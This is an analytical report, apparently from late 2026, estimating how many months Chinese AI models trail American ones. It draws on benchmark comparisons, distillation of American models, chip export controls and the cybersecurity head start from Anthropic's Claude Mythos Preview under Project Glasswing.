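The percentage means little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. The 39-point gap is 2.7 per cent of ratings of roughly 1,450. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points lower, the same gap would be almost 9 per cent, but voters would still prefer the American model 56 per cent of the time. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 3 per cent, from October 2026, is no easier to interpret. Converting either figure into months requires knowing the scale behind it and how fast the leading models' scores were rising.

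Arena is also a better guide than CAISI's tests to which chatbot people will like, but a worse one to what only the leading model can do. A 39-point lead on Arena means 1.25 times the odds of winning a vote, whereas GPT-5.5 had 14 times V4's odds of solving a CAISI task. People ask Arena's models many questions that any good model can answer, and then vote partly on style. CAISI's tests include long technical tasks that the weaker model fails.

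### Kimi K3 under different measures

Many people concluded from Moonshot's Kimi K3 that China had caught up. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old.

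Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and publishes a combined Intelligence Index, put Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. On Epoch AI's benchmarks, the picture was different. Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The analyst scaling01 worked out the lag on each measure within days of the release:

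| Measure | Lag by nearest American models, months | Lag by trend lines, months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 | 2.9 |
| ECI (preliminary score) | 4.4–5.3 | 6.1 |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 | – |

The nearest-model figures are easy to reproduce. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and below Fable 5, then 37 days old. On the ECI, it ranked between two OpenAI models from February and March.

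Most of the difference between the rows comes from the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is particularly good at them. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had a similar emphasis, with 24 testing agents or image understanding and none testing advanced mathematics, cybersecurity, biology or very long documents. The ECI includes mathematics and gives more credit for hard tests. According to scaling01, the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness, while the ECI is closer to measuring general capability.

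Developers also train for the tests that customers look at. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. The practice is common across the industry, so it inflates American scores too. But a developer that is behind can see which public tests to buy data for, so it may close the gap on those tests faster than on others. According to Interconnects, GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, is probably narrower than the best American models despite its good scores.

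The six-week and seven-month estimates are both right, because the gap depends on the task. In July 2026, a software company choosing a coding assistant would have lost little by using Kimi K3, but a mathematician would have been better off with an American model from December 2025.

The uncertainty is large even on a single index. Epoch AI later raised Kimi K3's score from scaling01's preliminary 155.5 to 157.3, with a 90 per cent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line passed the bottom of that interval in early December 2025 and the top in mid-April 2026. Kimi K3 could therefore have been three to seven months behind, even if the American trend line were exact. Newspapers often present changes of a month or two between reports as news, but these changes are smaller than the error.

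The trend lines also led to opposite forecasts. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, where they were improving faster, but would never catch up on the ECI.

### Which American models China is behind

National comparisons use the best model from each country, and in the summer of 2026 the best American models came from two companies. On 1 September, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Fable 5 at 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. Google's best model scored 157.1, xAI's 156.2 and Meta's 155.2. All three were a few weeks newer than Kimi K3 but scored slightly below it. Its small leads over them are within the margin of error, but three of the richest American technology companies were at best level with a Chinese start-up.

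The American lead was therefore a lead by OpenAI and Anthropic. It would have shrunk to nothing if both had stopped, whatever the other American companies did. American capital and unrestricted access to chips are not enough to put a company at the frontier.

Companies that fall behind can catch up. Google returned to the front group in October with Gemini 4. Amazon took longer, and its Ergo model reached the level of Anthropic's Fable 5 after 177 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That figure comes from a new index with little track record. If it is right, Amazon was about as far behind Anthropic as China usually is behind the United States.

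Unreleased models complicate the comparison further. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected partners got access on 7 April, and the public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, on 9 June. A comparison of public models alone would therefore have missed this level of capability for three and a half months. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but scaling01 suspects that American developers test theirs for longer before release, which could make the true lag about a month longer than the lag between public models.

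Hidden models don't necessarily lengthen the backward-looking lag. Mythos Preview was far better than Kimi K3, so outsiders can't tell from its existence when an American laboratory first had a model as good as Kimi K3. They would need the dates of earlier internal models. Mythos Preview does show that the best American model was more capable than public scores suggested, though the difference varied by subject. In CAISI's July tests, it scored 80 per cent on PortBench, against 42 per cent for GLM-5.2, but the publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

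### The gap in late 2026

In the two months after Kimi K3 came out, Chinese developers released mostly small, cheap models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of flagships. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writes that people began to ask whether Chinese models were finished. On 24 October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. 佘 took this as a sign that China was back.

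By late November the gap looked wide again. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The equivalent gap in July was three points.

The two gaps aren't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, replacing a coding benchmark with a newer version and adding an office automation test with private tasks. If open-weight models do worse on private tests, adding the private test would by itself have widened the gap. The size of the gap at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release is also unclear. 佘 reported that Artificial Analysis expected the model to bring the best open models within three points of the closed ones, while EconoTimes put it 11 or 12 points behind.

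Ranks on the same version of the index are more reliable. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, scored 51 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three months later and scored lower, so it was at least three months behind at release, even on an index that had favoured Moonshot's previous model. By early December the minimum gap had grown to more than four months.

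Published estimates for this period are higher. Ahmed cites Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 and reports that the lag may reach nine months. Six or seven months is close to Epoch AI's average since 2023, so there is little sign of a lasting change in the gap. Nine months would be unusual, but a winter with few Chinese releases could produce it even if neither country's rate of progress changed.

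The lag is longer when projected forward. In July, scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview. Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's score only on its own version of the ECI, and that score converted to about 161 on the ECI itself, with a range from 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line would reach 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's limited release, with a 90 per cent range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai would reach it in late December 2026, because each company was improving faster than the overall Chinese trend.

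No Chinese model had demonstrably matched Mythos Preview by 5 December 2026. Epoch AI gives Opus 5 a score of 161.6, about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was below Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. This comparison is indirect, and a Chinese laboratory may have a better model that it hasn't released. If none does, Mythos Preview has gone unmatched for eight months since its limited release, and for more than nine since Anthropic's staff began using it.

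## How following developers catch up and what holds them back

Chinese developers have roughly a sixteenth of America's AI computing power, but they have been only about seven months behind on average since 2023. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that the shortage of compute alone should put them about 13 months behind. Good engineering explains some of the difference, and help from American companies, some of it intentional, explains much of the rest.

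### Papers, demonstrations and open models

Followers can use published research for free. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. American companies also learn from Chinese ones. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly assigned teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

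A company that keeps its methods secret still shows its rivals what is possible, as OpenAI did with o1. Researchers had long suspected that a model would solve harder problems if it did more computing before each answer, but until o1 they didn't know whether this would keep working at a large scale.

DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1 came out, but it may already have been working on the idea, and it may have used OpenAI's models to help build R1. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

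Other researchers copied from o1 openly. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. One of them, a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, dates from November 2024, only two months after o1's release. The university's researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. So o1 helped other developers both through what anyone could learn from its release and through answers that required access to the model.

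A follower can skip the most expensive part of the work by starting from an open-weight model that somebody else has trained. DeepSeek, for example, built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama. Open weights help Chinese developers catch up less now, since the best American models are closed and most of the best open ones are Chinese.

### Distillation

Developers who distil a stronger model train their own model on its answers, and can also use it to grade their model's work or write practice tasks. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

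The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, defines "adversarial distillation" as large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. An American company that did the same to Anthropic would fall outside this definition, which gives some support to China's complaint about double standards.

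Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers reach the model through resellers that run networks of fake accounts. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges by three developers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, were much larger:

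| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

The developers also reacted quickly to new releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

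Only Anthropic can see the records behind these counts, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American accusations as groundless, but it denied wrongdoing more than it denied distillation, which it defended as common practice. It also said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models.

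Gokce (2026) reported in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. China's foreign ministry credited self-reliance, and Moonshot credited changes to the model's architecture. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 became public, so Fable's answers could have shaped only the last part of Kimi K3's training. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot sending requests mainly to Claude Opus, an older and weaker line of models.

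### How much distillation is worth

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained. Alibaba had more than six times as many as Moonshot between May and July, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than Alibaba's best model at the time. Some of the exchanges weren't meant for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own.

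80,000 Hours cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that distillation closes about half of the gap and helps as much as having four times as many chips. This fits the compute figures. If a sixteenfold disadvantage in compute puts a developer 13 months behind, and each doubling of the disadvantage adds the same delay, then each doubling adds three and a quarter months. Having four times as many chips would therefore save six and a half months, which is the difference between the lag predicted from compute and the lag that 80,000 Hours reports.

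The estimate leaves nothing for talent, published research or better engineering, so it is probably too high. Three American security agencies went further in a joint advisory, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise accepts that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start a new model on reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

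Distillation is also limited because a student model can learn from its teacher only what the teacher can already do. The Shanghai researchers who copied from o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### American models as research assistants, and theft

Chinese developers also use American models to do AI research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to work on model architecture and build training environments, SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs, and Z.ai used it to filter training data and judge the answers of Z.ai's own models.

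This weakens one argument for a growing American lead. If AI roughly doubles the pace of research at Anthropic, as METR's study suggested, a competitor with access to the same models gets part of that benefit. The leader's only exclusive benefit is the extra speed it gets from models it hasn't released. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which the general public couldn't use. Keeping the best model private therefore protects a lead, but the developer gives up most of the sales.

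Stealing a model's files would be the quickest way to catch up, but there is little public evidence of it. Arbel and Tokson mention one known breach of a major AI company in which intruders took proprietary data, and they suspect that others went unnoticed. They think AI companies' security is often too weak to keep out skilled state hackers. There is far more evidence of distillation, though companies can also detect it more easily than a skilled theft because their own records show the millions of exchanges involved.

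### Smuggled and rented chips

Developers that copy the leaders still need chips. According to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027.

Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a kind normally used for games and design, which fall just below the limits in the export rules. Other chips are smuggled in, and one network replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Anthropic's *2028* paper notes a larger case, in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

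Renting chips abroad has been the main way for Chinese companies to use Nvidia's best chips. Until November 2026, American rules stopped Nvidia from selling them to Chinese companies but didn't stop those companies from using them in a data centre abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a cluster in Norway, and most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

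### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from 11-fold to 50-fold, mostly because they count different things:

| Source | American advantage | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25-fold in 2026, 50-fold in 2027 | Processing power of the chips that Nvidia and Huawei produce |
| 80,000 Hours | About 50-fold | AI computing power that each country produces |
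| 80,000 Hours | About 16-fold | AI computing power that each country has |
| A study cited by Anthropic | About 11-fold | Computing power each country could use if Washington tightened its controls |

The first row is the inverse of Anthropic's figures for Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, which are 4 per cent and then 2 per cent. It leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design, and China's other chipmakers.

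The 50-fold and 16-fold figures are compatible. If American chips supply two-thirds of China's computing power, Chinese chips supply the other third. America has 16 times China's total, and so 48 times that third. The match is rough because the two-thirds is a forecast and one year's production differs from the total in use. The 11-fold estimate is harder to explain, because it assumes tighter controls but is smaller than 80,000 Hours' estimate of America's advantage today. The two estimates must measure different things.

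Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that the United States produced perhaps a hundred times as many. Multiplied together, these figures would imply a 400-fold advantage, far above every other estimate.

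Comparing companies may be better than comparing countries, since no company can use all of its country's chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. Chinese developers will struggle to close the gap because they earn so much less. Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China's AI capabilities* gave forecasts that leading Chinese companies would spend more than $70 billion on infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $490 billion in the United States.

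A sixteenfold disadvantage in compute puts a developer only months behind, because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggested that this requirement falls sixtyfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could repeat the leader's result after about eight months. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, it would take about 14 months. A critic objected that the sixtyfold figure depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Such models are unusually easy to match with less compute.

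A chip shortage hurts a developer more when it has to serve customers. Within days of releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot acknowledged complaints that it was slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A Chinese developer whose model is six months behind in ability can be much further behind in how many copies it can run, which benchmarks don't measure.

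### The restrictions of autumn 2026

American companies and the US government closed some of these channels in the autumn. On 12 October, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers could extract, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. On 19 November, a Commerce Department rule extended chip controls to rented computing. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with the computing power of more than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Those already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

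*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes the first effects. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. If it loses all its overseas computing, it expects the interval to grow to a year or more, which could delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027.

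These sources are anonymous, and a company that has missed a deadline has a reason to blame the US government. The chip rule also can't explain much of what happened before the end of November, because it had only just taken effect and existing providers could carry on until February. If American measures caused Z.ai's missed deadline or the wide gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro that month, they were mainly the safeguards against distillation.

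Blocking distillation and cutting off rented chips should take effect at different speeds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mostly affects post-training, in which developers refine an existing model, so it slows minor updates first. Losing rented chips affects pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a new flagship model.

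Chinese developers are already looking for ways round both. Moonshot has started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to one of the Reuters sources, and is trying to rent computing in Europe. Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99 per cent therefore overstates how much Chinese developers lost. When one company adds safeguards, distillers may mostly switch to its competitors' models.

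But enforcement has worked before. When the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours.

### Do the controls make China stronger?

Critics of export controls say the controls force Chinese companies to become more efficient and to build their own chip industry. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell more chips to China, argued for keeping Chinese developers on American technology.

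Some evidence from DeepSeek and other developers supports the claim about efficiency. Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times its size. But when Chinese developers publish their efficient methods, American companies can soon use them too, on many more chips.

The critics have a stronger argument about chips. Chinese technology companies have traditionally spent between half and three-quarters of their capital budgets on foreign chips, Goldman Sachs told Semafor. Controls send some of that money to Chinese chipmakers, which gives them customers and practice. A country can learn a lot by making something badly for years, as China did with the J-20 fighter.

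So far, the results have been poor. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). China can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need, and only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese memory. The Chinese government also wants a domestic chip industry regardless of US policy. It launched its main programmes years before the controls, and when the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, it told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it. Lifting the controls might therefore slow the Chinese chip industry less than the critics expect.

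Both sides could be right at different times. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term, but he expects China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. His proposed test is how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether such chips can sustain long training runs.

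### Does a faster leader pull followers along?

Neither of two claims about how a lead changes fits the measurements very well. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader who speeds up "may well pull in competitors" instead of leaving them behind, while Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute compounds into a growing lead.

On Epoch AI's index, American progress sped up from 6 points a year to 14 after September 2024, while Chinese developers' lag in months showed no lasting trend. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the old speed and about 8 at the new one. Chinese developers reached each level of capability sooner than they would have if American progress had stayed slow. That matches part of what Arbel and Tokson predict, but the capability gap grew. Anthropic's theory was no more accurate, because the lag in months didn't grow.

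If Chinese developers depended on American work, we would expect their lag to stay constant. If they copy every advance seven months after it appears, they stay seven months behind however fast the leader moves. But the lag between two developers that never looked at each other's work would also stay constant if they improved at the same rate.

The change of speed in 2024 helps a little in choosing between these explanations. If Chinese developers had kept improving by 6 points a year while American ones moved to 14, a seven-month lag would have grown to about 17 months by September 2026. Epoch AI's scores put it at six. Chinese developers must have sped up as well, and the o1 case shows how they could have learned to. Still, both countries might have sped up for a common reason, such as better chips or ideas that were already public. Only a change that affects one side and not the other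 can separate dependence from coincidence:

| What happens | If China depends on American work | If the two efforts are independent |
|---|---|---|
| American developers slow down | Chinese progress slows some months later | China keeps its pace and the lag shrinks |
| American developers block distillation | The lag grows | The lag stays the same |
| An American developer keeps a model private | China takes longer than usual to match it | China matches it on the usual schedule |
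| China gets very close to the frontier | It slows down, with less left to copy | It may overtake |

The evidence so far suggests that following developers depend at least partly on American models. American safeguards could have delayed Z.ai and Moonshot only if both were relying on those models. Kimi K3 was also particularly good at coding and agent tasks, which Anthropic lists among the main targets of distillation. This is weaker evidence, because customers pay for those skills and an independent developer would have worked on them too.

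Mythos Preview offers a test of the third row. If the lag is counted from its limited release, a Chinese model was due to match it in early November, and none demonstrably did. If the lag is counted from the day the public got a model of similar strength, the match is due in early January 2027. A Chinese match around then would suggest that followers start catching up when they can use a model, rather than when it first exists. One case would prove little, because the lag varies so much.

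Anthropic's theory will also be tested if the restrictions hold. Under the rule that each doubling of the compute disadvantage adds three and a quarter months to China's lag, ending distillation would raise the lag from six and a half months to 13, on the Institute for Progress's generous estimate of what distillation is worth. If China then lost half its computing power, the lag would rise to about 16 months. Both lags are within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, so it could get that lead without any compounding.

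If the American lead were compounding, China's lag would keep growing even after the ratio of American to Chinese compute stopped changing. That ratio may not settle soon, since Anthropic expects Huawei's output to halve relative to Nvidia's in 2027. Analysts will therefore need to track both countries' compute as well as their models' scores, or they could mistake the effect of a growing chip shortage for compounding.

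## Evidence from cybersecurity: the head start of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-observed case of a company using a short lead in AI. In April 2026, Anthropic's model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and combining them into attacks, and no rival had announced an equal. Anthropic kept the model from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that defend important software so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

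Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage credits. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic stood to gain from the publicity and from partners paying for further use after the credits ran out, but the developers of both programs have fixed these flaws, which is good evidence that they were real.

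### What a head start has to achieve

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until the developers confirm that the flaw is real and write a patch (a correction to the code), and users install the patch. A head start helps only if all of this happens before attackers can find the same flaw.

Suppose attackers get an equally good model 26 weeks after defenders do. A defender finds a flaw in week 9, then spends three weeks checking it and two weeks writing a patch. Most users install the patch over the next nine weeks, so they are safe by week 23, three weeks before the attackers catch up. If the attackers had got their model in week 13, the patch wouldn't have been ready.

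Once a patch is released, attackers can also study it to find the flaw it repairs and target people who haven't installed it yet. Anthropic's researchers reported in June that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. People who install patches late are therefore safer if the models available to attackers are worse at this task.

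A repaired flaw usually stays repaired, so the benefit of a few months' lead could outlast the lead itself. In IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026), Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, hoped to "drain the swamp of vulnerabilities" before attackers arrived with a later model. But programmers keep introducing new flaws, and better models find old ones that earlier models missed, so defenders would probably have to repeat the search and repairs with each new generation of models.

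### Firefox and Microsoft

The strongest evidence for the head start comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic wrote in its *2028* paper that access to Mythos Preview had let Mozilla fix almost 20 times as many security flaws in Firefox in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. The ratio is correct, since the monthly figures that Willison (2026) reproduces add up to 258 fixes in 2025, or 21.5 a month, and Mozilla fixed 423 in April.

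Mythos Preview was not responsible for all of these fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of them to the model's work on Firefox 150 and roughly 37 to its work on other releases. Together that is about 308, or 14 times the 2025 average. Outsiders reported 41 flaws, and Mozilla found the rest with other AI models and older techniques. Fixes had also already risen to 61 in February and 76 in March, around the time Mozilla began working with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could use. So a publicly available model may have roughly tripled the rate before Mozilla benefited much from the private one.

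Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws in Firefox 150 as highly serious. That doesn't mean the model prevented 180 attacks, because an attacker usually needs several flaws to take over the browser, and Mozilla doesn't normally test whether a flaw would work in a real attack. Many of the model's own attempts failed against defences that Mozilla had added years earlier.

Mozilla could use its head start because its engineers had already built a system that ran models on many parts of the code at once, tested each suspected flaw and removed duplicates. When Mythos Preview became available, they switched the system to it. More than 100 people then contributed code to the fixes. This fits Horowitz's theory that an organisation has to change how it works to benefit from a new technology.

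Microsoft, another Glasswing partner, fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). It credited language models for the volume. Microsoft had said in the spring that its patches would "continue trending larger for some time", as Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported. But several other strong models were on the market by October, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from early access to Mythos Preview.

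### Four per cent or twelve

The evidence against comes mostly from open-source software, which anyone may use and inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans many open-source programs, reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers and publishes a ledger of what happens next. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reviewed that ledger harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found that the ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed on 2 November. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so about 4 per cent of the total of 5,083 were marked as fixed.

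Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) lists 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws on the same date, or about 12 per cent. Cornelißen (2026) explains the difference in *Glasswing*. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers later released a patch, even if they never answered the report, while only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Twelve per cent is therefore the better estimate of the share of reported flaws that maintainers have repaired. Neither number measures how many users have installed the patches, as Anthropic acknowledges.

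Earlier counts show that the percentage on any one date means little. Openwall (2026) published a message in May that quotes the dashboard as it stood then, and VulnCheck (2026) examined the ledger in September.

| Date in 2026 | Basis of the count | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic's dashboard | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 8 September | Status in the ledger | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
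| 2 November | Status in the ledger | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
| 2 November | Anthropic's dashboard | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

In the ledger, the share of reported flaws that had been fixed halved in eight weeks, even though the number of fixes rose, because Anthropic more than doubled the number of reports. Over half of the reports in November were less than eight weeks old, and many maintainers had barely had time to read them. The share will fall whenever Anthropic reports faster, even if maintainers work just as quickly. A trivial flaw also counts the same as one that could expose millions of people.

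Following a single batch of reports avoids the first problem, because new reports can't lower the share that has been patched. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, only 39 per cent of them had a known patch by 2 November, more than five months later. Some of the reports were probably duplicates or mistakes that needed no patch, but this is still a poor result.

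The quality of the reports varied too. Outside security firms checked only a sixth of the 37,966 possible flaws that the models had found, and confirmed 94 per cent of those they checked. Since October Anthropic has also offered maintainers unchecked reports. By early November Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had judged 25 of these, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as minor. Curl is carefully inspected and so isn't typical, but every false report takes time that a maintainer could spend on a real flaw.

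The partners' work on their own software is harder to judge. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), and Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source programs. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 patches, based on figures from 33 organisations. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026) notes that fewer than half of the organisations disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so dividing patches by flaws, which gives 7 per cent, doesn't show what share was fixed. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger than the survey suggests. Outsiders can't check that, since companies often repair their own products without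 telling anyone.

Firefox and the open-source ledger therefore probably lie near opposite ends of the range in developers' ability to handle vulnerability reports and release fixes. Mozilla had a large staff, a system for handling reports and control over its own releases, none of which a volunteer maintaining a small program has.

### How far behind was Kimi K3?

The defenders' head start ends when attackers can use an equally good model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, 100 days after the Glasswing announcement, was an obvious candidate because it was open-weight and had nearly matched Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. The British and American governments' AI institutes tested it together and published the results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

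One test gave the models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measured how far they could get towards an attack exploiting each one. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target run any program. The other test was a simulated break-in of a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

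| Result | Kimi K3 | Best models for cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that led to code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the break-in | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Break-ins completed | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The first row is the clearest sign of a lead. Kimi K3 failed on all 41 flaws, while the best models succeeded on about half. Luck alone can't account for that gap. If Kimi K3 had a 7 per cent chance of success on each flaw, it would fail on all 41 about one time in twenty, so its true rate is unlikely to be much higher. All 41 flaws are in one piece of software, however, so the gap might be smaller elsewhere.

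This is also the skill that matters after a developer releases a patch. People who were slow to update Chrome would have been much safer if attackers had had only Kimi K3 rather than one of the best models. General indexes did not reflect this difference because they consist mostly of other tasks.

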